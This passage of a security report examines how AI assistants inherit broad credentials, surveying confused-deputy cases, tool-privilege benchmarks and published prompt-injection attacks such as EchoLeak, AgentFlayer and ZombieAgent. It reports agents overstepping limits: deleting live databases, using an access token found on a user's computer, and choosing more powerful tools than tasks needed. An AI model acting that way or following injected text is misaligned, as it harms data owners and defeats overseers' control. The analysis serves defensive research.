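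ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". Each agent had permission to do what it did. But the user still obtained a ticket that ServiceNow's access rules barred him from reading, which makes this a confused deputy problem whatever the vendor intended. Costello worked with test accounts and did not report any real attacks. AppOmni used the findings to promote a monitoring product, but some of the remedies it recommends are free, such as putting agents on separate teams and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions.

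(ServiceNow also patched a separate vulnerability in Now Assist in October 2025, which CyberScoop reported alongside this research. Installing that patch is a different matter from changing the discovery settings.)

Copilot Studio has a similar feature, through which one assistant can act using the account of another assistant's maker. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* describes a customer support assistant that sends email from its owner's mailbox. Another employee connects his own assistant to it and sends whatever he likes from the official address. The setting that permits such connections was on by default. The owner could not see which assistants had connected to hers, and her assistant's activity tab did not record the calls.

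Zenity describes the support assistant as open to all others in its environment, but according to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, the person making the connection must own the other assistant or have been given access to it. That limits the danger to assistants that somebody has shared. However, sharing an assistant with a colleague may also let the colleague build on it, which is more access than many makers would expect to give. Microsoft made multi-agent systems generally available in 2026, according to its *New and improved* (2026).

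### Two grants that look acceptable

An invented example shows how this can go wrong without an attacker. Priya, a sales manager who can read all 50,000 customer records, builds a records assistant whose lookup tool runs under her account. She shares it only with Tom, her deputy, and lets him edit it. Tom can already read the same records, so he gains no new access to them.

Tom later builds a staff assistant that answers the whole company's questions about office procedures. Colleagues keep asking it who handles which customer, so he connects it to the records assistant. He is entitled to see everything the records assistant can show him, and he has stored no credential of his own. A reviewer who looked at the staff assistant's own tools would find nothing sensitive.

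An employee who is allowed to read 200 customer records asks the staff assistant about a customer outside those 200. The staff assistant passes the question to the records assistant, which looks up the record.

| Who asks | Account that acts | Records the assistant can read | Records the person gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Priya's | 50,000 | 0 |
| Tom | Priya's | 50,000 | 0 |
| Employee, through the staff assistant | Priya's | 50,000 | 49,800 |

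Priya approved Tom, and Tom approved a link between two assistants. Neither decided to let the employee see 49,800 more records, and the database will log the employee's lookups under Priya's name. If the lookup tool had used end-user credentials, the database would have rejected the lookups.

A sharing requirement might interrupt the chain. Microsoft says some authentication setups require the owner to share the second assistant with the first one's users as well. A request to share the records assistant with the entire company would probably make Priya stop and think. In setups without that requirement, she may never hear about the connection.

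### Finding dangerous combinations in advance

Companies could look for such chains before they deploy assistants. Christophe Parisel proposes a method for this in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). He argues that least privilege is necessary but insufficient because it examines each identity's permissions separately. His method maps which assistants can influence which others, then checks what they could do together.

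The method first measures how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. The distance between two equally sensitive actions in different parts of Finance is about 0.055.

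An assistant can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way because a reply may carry a prompt injection back. The map keeps a link only if the distance between the pair's actions reaches a threshold that the company chooses (0.219 in the example). A separate limit of 0.5 applies to the actions that any one assistant holds or can reach through others.

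In one of his examples, two assistants both stay under that limit. The first writes market-risk reports and submits evidence to a review queue. The second reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource that the first wants to read. Each job seems reasonable, but the first assistant can shape the evidence for a decision about its own access, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. A reviewer who checks each assistant's permissions separately could easily approve both.

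The method has not yet been tested on a real company's permissions, and its results depend on someone describing the resources, approval rights and links correctly. Its distance measure also does not distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. If both assistants in the example worked only within Finance, their distance would fall below the 0.219 threshold, the map would drop the link, and the method would miss the same manipulation. A company could lower the threshold, but would then have more links to review.

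For Priya and Tom, the map could show that the staff assistant reaches customer records through the records assistant, and the method would require someone to authorise that link explicitly. It would not count the 49,800 records the employee gains access to, because Parisel models assistants and their actions but not the people who use them. The reviewer would still have to ask who can chat with the staff assistant and whose account is used to answer them.

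## What changes when a model, not a fixed workflow, chooses the action?

A reviewer who knows who can reach an assistant and whose account it uses can work out the most it could do. How its actions are chosen determines what it does within that limit. The maker of a fixed workflow chooses the action, the order of the steps and most of the arguments when building it, so the workflow uses little of what a very broad credential allows. When a model makes all of these choices at run time, it could take any action that the connector supports and the credential permits.

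### One connector, two uses

The help desk connector has 12 actions and uses a maker's account that can read and edit 50,000 customer records. Suppose the maker starts with a fixed workflow. When a ticket arrives, the workflow looks up the customer record by the sender's email address and copies the contract number into the ticket. It uses one of the connector's actions, and only the address in the query changes from ticket to ticket. The other 11 actions are still available, but no step calls them.

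She then adds the same connection to an assistant and leaves all 12 actions on. One edits a single record. Another might edit every record that matches a filter the model writes.

| | Workflow | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it can call | 1 | 12 |
| Who decides the order | Maker | Model |
| Record it looks up | The one with the sender's address | Any record the model asks for |
| Permissions the account holds on customer records | 100,000 | 100,000 |
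| Most permissions that one ticket can put to use | 1 | 100,000 |

In the formula E = P(h) ∩ S ∩ A, the account's rights, P(h), and the token's scopes, S, are the same in both columns, and only A differs. The workflow might read thousands of records over a year, but it reads one per ticket and can't edit any.

Fixed steps don't protect against everything. The Tymshare compiler was a fixed program, but it overwrote the billing records because a customer could supply one argument. Makers can bring an assistant closer to a fixed workflow by switching off actions or setting some inputs in advance. But each restriction prevents the assistant from handling some requests, and makers build assistants largely to handle requests they didn't foresee.

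When a model chooses the actions, it is hard to decide what an assistant should be allowed to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An assistant has no such code to check, and nobody knows what privilege it needs until the user gives it a task. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The assistant needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which doesn't require writing anything in GitLab. Software could work out a new set of permissions from scratch, but the assistant would have to discard what it had read so far,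 because untrusted text in that material might influence which permissions it gets next.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a coding assistant connects to the code-hosting service GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository its user can open. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, but it needs only two, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

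### Broad credentials came first

Credentials were too broad long before models used them. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, studied IFTTT, a service that then ran simple rules for 11 million users, such as saving each new Instagram picture to Dropbox. They compared the operations IFTTT offered with what its OAuth tokens permitted, testing tokens with the same scopes as IFTTT's own. The tokens allowed more than IFTTT needed in every case they reported:

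- IFTTT had no action for deleting files from Google Drive, because deletion was too risky. Its token could delete them anyway.
- The token for Particle, which makes small programmable chips, could replace the software on a customer's chip.
- MyFox, a home security system, had no scopes at all. Its token could stop a camera recording and switch on the heating.

Three services are too few to estimate a rate for the whole platform, and the researchers weren't trying to. Their explanation applies well beyond IFTTT. Online services offered only coarse scopes, and IFTTT asked each user for permission once per service instead of once per rule. This spared users repeated prompts, but each request had to cover every rule they might create later.

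Similar findings come from other kinds of automation. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* reports that Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in 2022 and found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Luo and colleagues observed in 2025 that full scopes were still usual on integration platforms. They pointed out that anyone who can read, send and delete a person's email has effectively taken over the account.

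Fernandes and his co-authors were worried about theft. Someone who broke into IFTTT could use its tokens to do things that no rule did. In normal operation, though, IFTTT never deleted a Drive file, because no rule could. A model couldn't delete one either if its connector had no delete action, however broad the token. But if a connector offers a dangerous action, a model might call it, while a fixed workflow that doesn't need it never will.

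### When a weaker tool would do

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often models choose more power than a task requires. They wrote 544 scenarios covering areas such as databases, healthcare and business administration. Each gave the model a task and six simulated tools, three standard and three with broader authority. Human reviewers and two models, one of which was also among the 11 tested, checked that any one of the six tools could finish the task, so that a model would have no good reason to choose a more powerful one.

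In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to record that an employee has a new manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system, with the usual notifications and audit log. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and bypasses the checks. Another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once.

The researchers also made the first call to each standard tool return a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool would work, and the powerful tools always worked. The model had five turns, and a case counted as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

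Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-v3.2, MiniMax-M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. No attacker was involved, and none of the tasks called for anything harmful.

Models mostly chose powerful tools after a standard tool had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, in 13 more after one standard tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. The headline figure therefore mainly measures how models react to tool failures. It shouldn't be read as the share of everyday requests that go wrong, because real services don't fail on the first call to every tool.

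A follow-up experiment supports this reading. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also removed the errors, but only for three small models. Without errors, one Qwen model's use of a powerful tool fell from 70.4% of scenarios to 8.1%, and another's fell from 87.7% to 6.1%.

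Those last two figures count every use of a powerful tool, including uses after the model had tried all the standard ones. The original measure excludes these late uses, which makes some models look much better than they are. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%. None of these uses was necessary, because every standard tool worked on the second try.

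Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool at any point in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The owner of a broad credential would want an assistant to fail this way, though it might frustrate the user.

### What reduced the effect

Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably stop them from choosing more privilege than a legitimate task needed. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

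Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that gave the highest reward for finishing with standard tools and penalized using a powerful tool too early. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests. All the models trained this way were small, and the training scenarios closely resembled the test, so the gains might not carry over to a company's real tools.

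Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried something cheaper. They added a label to each tool's description that gave its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show what each one did:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
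|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly just delayed it. The model tried the standard tools, got an error from each, and then chose a powerful one anyway. The instruction did more to prevent this, and the instruction and labels together did the most. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use on any model, so the effect depended on the privilege information, not just the extra text.

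The instruction may work less well in practice than in this benchmark, because it tells the model to retry and here a retry always works. If a standard tool stayed down, the model would have to choose between leaving the task unfinished and using a more powerful tool. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a more powerful tool than it needed in about two scenarios out of five. Labels and instructions leave the powerful tools available, while software can remove them from the model's list.

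Both experiments used simulated tools, and several of the models now have successors, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. The differences between models are more informative because each experiment gave every model the same tools.

### Two accidents

In December 2025, Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Kiro can make changes to running systems. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

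Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error" and not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The cause, in its account, was a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon did not confirm or deny in its post that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. (It did deny the newspaper's claim that a second such incident had affected AWS.)

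The other accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding assistant, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, hosted by Railway, and its backups with a single request. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said the deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

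In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of an AI assistant that deleted a customer's database, though nobody had told it to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, the assistant found an access token stored on the user's computer and used it to call Railway's API directly. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. The API treated the request like one from a script and deleted the database immediately, whereas a person deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and gave the API the same 48-hour delay.

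Neither assistant was working through an enterprise connector, which limits what these accidents show about connectors. A connector with no delete action would have blocked both deletions. The PocketOS assistant was not restricted to a fixed list of actions. It could run commands and had found a token, so A in the formula grew to include every operation in Railway's API. In that situation, no one has to steal a token to use the kind of excess privilege that Fernandes and colleagues found in IFTTT's tokens. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server instead and says its predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That overstates the protection, since a model can still misuse the tools it is given.

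### Is this just misconfiguration?

Amazon argued that the Kiro outage could also have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or through a manual action. The argument has a lot of merit. Whichever model was in use, a narrower role would have prevented the outage, and a single-project token might have protected the PocketOS database. Engineers also delete things by mistake, and the evidence from IFTTT and GitHub shows that companies were granting excessive permissions years before they had AI assistants.

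The comparison is weaker for ordinary software than for people. A conventional script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written a deletion into it or a bug had produced one. It helps to separate how much an assistant can do from how likely it is to do it. A simple way to write the risk of unneeded actions is

R = Σ p(e) × c(e)

where the sum runs over every permission e in E, p(e) is the chance that the assistant uses that permission when the task doesn't require it, and c(e) is the damage that would follow. Misconfiguration makes E larger. In a workflow that works as designed, p(e) is zero for everything outside the written steps, so an oversized E can sit there harmlessly for years. With a model, p(e) may be small for each permission, but it is no longer zero.

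In Yang and colleagues' tool-choice test, every model had the same six tools, so E did not vary, but the rates ranged from 2.6% to 64.9%. The difference comes from the models, not the configuration.

Amazon's response also went beyond permissions by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which checks the decision as well as the role. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* gives a likely reason. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval before making such changes, but not in the cases the newspaper described. If that's right, Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions without the usual second approval.

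Both companies had reasons to favour their own explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame the role. Railway runs the service that deleted the data, and Abdelwahab emphasises how loosely an assistant's actions can relate to its instructions, though he also admits that Railway's token settings were confusing and its API too quick to delete. Together, the two accounts describe the same kind of accident, in which a credential allowed far too much and a model used the excess permissions.

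Calling the problem misconfiguration also assumes that a correct configuration exists. The ticket workflow has one, since its maker could in principle grant one query and nothing more, but a general assistant's permissions may be correct only for the current task. In the GitHub example, a token that can only read one repository is right for summarising its issues, but too narrow if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

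## How have attackers used an assistant's inherited permissions?

Nobody intended the deletions by Kiro and the PocketOS assistant, but an attacker wants a particular action and can make it more likely by putting text where the model will read it. In the risk formula, the attacker tries to raise p(e) for whichever permission is useful enough to justify the effort.

In most of these attacks, an outsider puts text where an assistant will read it, such as in an email, a support ticket or a shared file. The assistant is acting with someone else's permissions, so if the model follows the text as an instruction, it can use those permissions to change data or send it out. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things an attacker needs to steal data: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions,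 and a way to get data back to the attacker. An attacker who only wants to change a record doesn't need the third.

The target service checks that the token is genuine, that its scopes cover the operation and that the account has the right to perform it. A request prompted by an attacker passes all three checks. If the help desk assistant requests record 17 from its database, the account, token and action are the same whether an employee asked about that customer or instructions in a hostile ticket prompted the request. Only the text the model read differs, and the database never receives it.

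Users may not notice an attack. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out that people tend to see only an assistant's final response, so an injected instruction can cause a harmful action without any sign of it in that response.

An outsider also has more to gain than a caller, who gains only what his own account lacks, E \ P(u). An outsider usually has no account in the target service, so P(u) is empty and he can gain everything in E.

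### Emails to a customer service assistant

Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer service assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The original, which Microsoft featured on its YouTube channel, read incoming email, looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right representative. Zenity's researchers connected their replica to the customer-records system Salesforce.

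The researchers posed as an outsider who knew only the assistant's email address. Their early emails got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. Later emails got it to reply with the contents of a file listing account owners, and then with customer records from Salesforce. Nobody at the fictional company had to click anything, because each incoming email triggered the assistant.

Zenity doesn't name the account behind the Salesforce connection, but no caller was present to sign in, so the lookup must have used a stored credential. In an event-triggered assistant, that credential is the maker's. The assistant's job required looking up one customer per email, but its Salesforce action could request any record the account could read.

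Zenity slightly overstates its evidence when it says it extracted the "entire" customer database. The assistant's reply contained dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. But an attacker could presumably have emailed again for more, since the assistant answered anyone.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Judging by Zenity's tests, the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to filter out injected text before the model reads it. It stopped the messages Zenity had used but didn't narrow the account's rights or the lookup action. Zenity predicted that other wordings would get through. Claw Times reports that in 2026 another company, Capsule Security, did find an injection flaw in Copilot Studio and a similar one in Agentforce, Salesforce's assistant platform.

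Zenity also advises makers to list the email addresses that may trigger an assistant. That would have kept out strangers, but a company that wants to help new customers by email can't list all their addresses in advance.

The attacker can also be the person using the assistant. The security company Tenable (2025) built a travel-booking assistant in Copilot Studio. Acting as a customer, a researcher typed an instruction that made the assistant change a stored price from $1,000 to $0, then booked a free tour. The assistant's permission to update the price list was enough for this attack, which didn't require any data to leave the company.

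### A support ticket and a service credential

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, who can write row-level rules that set which rows of a table each user may read or change. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an assistant could bypass these rules without breaking them.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recounts a scenario in which a developer connects the coding assistant Cursor to a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server. The database holds support tickets written by customers, one of which contains an injected instruction. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the model reads the instruction, fetches private data from elsewhere in the database and writes it into the ticket conversation, where the customer can read it.

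The row-level rules were switched on, but they had no effect because Cursor used a credential called the service role, which Supabase exempts from them. As with the shared accounts described earlier, the credential belonged to software, and its rights did not depend on the developer's request. In the formula, P(h) was the whole database, so when the developer asked for a list of tickets, anyone who had written one of them could reach all the data.

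The assistant also leaked the data by an unusual route. It wrote the data to a table that the customer was entitled to read, rather than emailing anyone or opening a web page. Writing to such a table is normal for support software. A read-only connection would have blocked that route, but it would still have let the model read too much.

This was a demonstration. There was no single bug to patch, because the credential worked as Supabase had designed it to. Supabase said it was working on tokens that would let customers choose which of its services a model could use and whether the model could write to them. It also promised clearer warnings and a detector for injected text, but acknowledged that the detector would not be perfect.

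### When the assistant has only the user's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from the emails and files that the employee can already open. It therefore works with the equivalent of end-user credentials rather than a maker's account. EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, worked against Copilot even though it had only the employee's access.

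The attacker only needed to send the employee one email. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, the email's hidden instructions could make it send out other material. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack bypassed several defenses, including Microsoft's classifier for injected text and a filter on links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could reach the data in Copilot's context, the material the model was working with at the time. That is less than everything the employee could open, but it could include confidential documents.

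Copilot never exceeded the employee's rights. It read documents the employee was allowed to read and passed text from them to an outsider who wasn't. The text left through a link in Copilot's output rather than an action such as "send email", so an administrator who reviewed a list of the assistant's actions would have missed this route. A in the formula therefore has to include every way the surrounding application can transmit information.

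Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak in May 2025. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, but the term refers to the widely used product, not to any known victim. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

ChatGPT's connectors raise the same problem for accounts that users link themselves, such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by Zvika Babo, describes an attack that also began with an email. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the hostile email along with the rest of the inbox, then sent private information to the attacker. Radware calls this "zero-click", but the user had to make an ordinary request first. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so software on the user's own computer could not block it.

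OpenAI had already restricted which links ChatGPT could open, to stop earlier attacks that hid stolen data in web addresses. Babo found a way around the restriction. He also showed that the damage could outlast one conversation:

- A shared file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the feature that keeps facts about a user between chats. ChatGPT then leaked data each time the user wrote to it.
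- The hostile email could collect addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server could send the same email to each of them.
- False entries in a user's stored medical history could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No data had to leave for this.

Radware points out that any service ChatGPT can read through a connector can be both an entry point for hostile text and a target for data theft. The number of possible pairings of entry point and target therefore grows faster than the number of connectors, from one with a single linked service to 25 with five. A comment on a public GitHub project could, in principle, lead to the theft of a file from Google Drive, even if each connection has sensible limits.

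Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 and soon added a version of the attack that he said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware demonstrated the attack but reported no victims. It sells protection for AI systems, as do most companies that publish such research.

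### Account takeovers through Meta's support tool

The clearest case of real abuse involved an AI support assistant that Meta, which owns Instagram, introduced in March 2026 to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. It also sent links to people who didn't own the account they named, at email addresses that had never belonged to that account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

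Instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day that intruders had briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Others advertised stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

The abuse had begun well before then. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected, but the true number may be smaller. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the company's count for that state as an upper bound because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets themselves.

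Press reports described hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta disputes this in its letter, saying that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code, because of a bug, failed to check the email address against the one on file. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form that called the same code would have been just as vulnerable, and the model's judgement hardly mattered. The attack also wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, since the attackers made their requests directly instead of hiding them in something the assistant read.

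In either version of events, the support system was a confused deputy. It had Meta's authority to send reset links for other people's accounts, and it used that authority for callers who lacked it. The attackers supplied an email address, much as the Tymshare customer supplied the name of the billing file.

Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the abuse. It cancelled the outstanding reset links, made the affected accounts pass a security check, and promised to fix the email check before relaunching. A spokesman said the problem had been fixed, but The Next Web reported that more users lost access to their accounts the following day. It also reported that people on Telegram said the method still worked.

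There is less public evidence of real attackers using prompt injection through enterprise connectors. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools for it. The people who write injected text aren't always criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba's cloud division had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The division described this as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop. The lack of known victims in the connector cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful attack produces valid requests that few companies would think to investigate.

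### Would end-user credentials have stopped these attacks?

The usual fix for an assistant that gives users its maker's access is to run it with each user's own credentials. This would have helped in only some of these cases.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Authority used | Effect of requiring the caller's own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio email assistant | Outsider, by email | Maker's stored credential | Attack fails, but so does the unattended assistant |
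| Travel-booking assistant | Caller | An account that could edit prices | Attack fails if customers can't edit prices |
| Supabase | Customer, in a ticket | Service role | Loss limited to what the developer's own account can read |
| EchoLeak | Outsider, by email | Employee's own access | None, since it was already in place |
| ZombieAgent | Outsider, by email or file | User's own access | None, since it was already in place |
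| Meta support tool | Caller | Meta's own authority | Impossible, because a locked-out user can't sign in |

These cases support the earlier point that end-user credentials stop a dishonest caller but not an outsider who exploits an honest one. EchoLeak and ZombieAgent both succeeded even with end-user credentials, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive data.

An unattended assistant that runs on its maker's credential gives the same access to everyone who writes to it, at any hour. If the assistant uses each end user's credentials instead, an attacker has to get text to someone whose account is worth using and wait for that person to ask the assistant for something. This makes an attack slower and its results less predictable, though ZombieAgent's ability to spread through address books would make up for some of that.

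Meta's tool couldn't simply be limited to its callers' permissions, because it served people who couldn't prove who they were in the normal way and needed authority they lacked. Many support assistants are in a similar position. They need some other check on each request, and in Meta's case comparing two email addresses would have been enough.

### How often current models follow injected text

Models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the hostile instructions are in third-party content rather than the user's request. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. OpenAI has retired an older test called "Connectors" because recent models almost always pass it.

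The rate depends heavily on the test and on how many times the attacker may try:

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks collected by Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks collected by Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
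| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Gray Swan tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Its set contains 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions, with goals such as stealing or destroying data. Where the table gives more than one attempt, the rate is the chance that at least one works. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. They are no longer current, but they show how much one model's results can vary with its surroundings.

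TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages don't measure a company's chance of a breach. Testers use attacks that they expect to be difficult, and most text that reaches an assistant isn't hostile. Connectors are a hard case because they can bring in content with hidden instructions. The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, but failed about 75 times as often when the instructions were hidden in content.

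A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.21%, a thousand emails would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be quite different, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they aren't. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts near-certain success against Opus 4.6 after 200 tries, but the measured rate was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have resisted every attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, could do better than the formula predicts.

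By contrast, Willison (2026) described a challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Opus 4.6, and none worked. The true success rate for attempts of that kind is therefore probably below 0.05%. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training was making these attacks much harder.

The challenge is good evidence about that assistant, which had explicit rules against revealing credentials or acting on instructions in emails, but weaker evidence about automated attackers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections, and found its own earlier models highly vulnerable to them. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain their better scores. An attacker with a comparable tool would probably be harder to stop than people writing emails by hand.

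### Planning for detection to fail

Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now treats prompt injection like social engineering, the deception of people into giving away access, and doesn't rely on its models to recognise every attack. A company expects that a convincing caller will sometimes fool its support staff, so it limits the refund they can each give without approval. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that reads messages from strangers. Before the fixes that Lang describes, attacks had worked half the time.

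In OpenAI's tests, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra cut the success rate per attack about eighteenfold, but it didn't reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. In the help desk example, moving the assistant from its maker's account to the new colleague's would cut the records it can reach from 50,000 to 200, a factor of 250, whichever model it used. The two improvements multiply, so a company has good reason to want both. An attacker can respond to better detection by sending more messages, but that can't give the colleague's account access to the other 49,800 records.

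Restrictions make an assistant less useful every day, even though a successful injection may never happen. For an assistant that only looks up public information, a well-trained model is probably enough without them. Restrictions are much easier to justify for an assistant that reads a public mailbox and can open customer records, because attempts take almost no effort and the company may not notice the one that works.

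OpenAI's own example of limiting impact is a mechanism called Safe Url. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, Safe Url either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission, Blockchain News reported. Because it checks the outgoing data, it can work even if the text that caused the request goes unnoticed. However, it depends on users reading the confirmation request before they approve it, and it covers only transmissions to third parties. In the Supabase case, the assistant wrote the data into a ticket that the attacker could already open, so the data never went to an outside address.

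## What can go wrong when accounts are linked and tokens are stored?

Flaws in account linking give an attacker their own connection to somebody else's account. The attacker can then use any action the connector offers without having to fool a model. Most of the attackers described so far had to get an assistant to misuse its rightful owner's connection.

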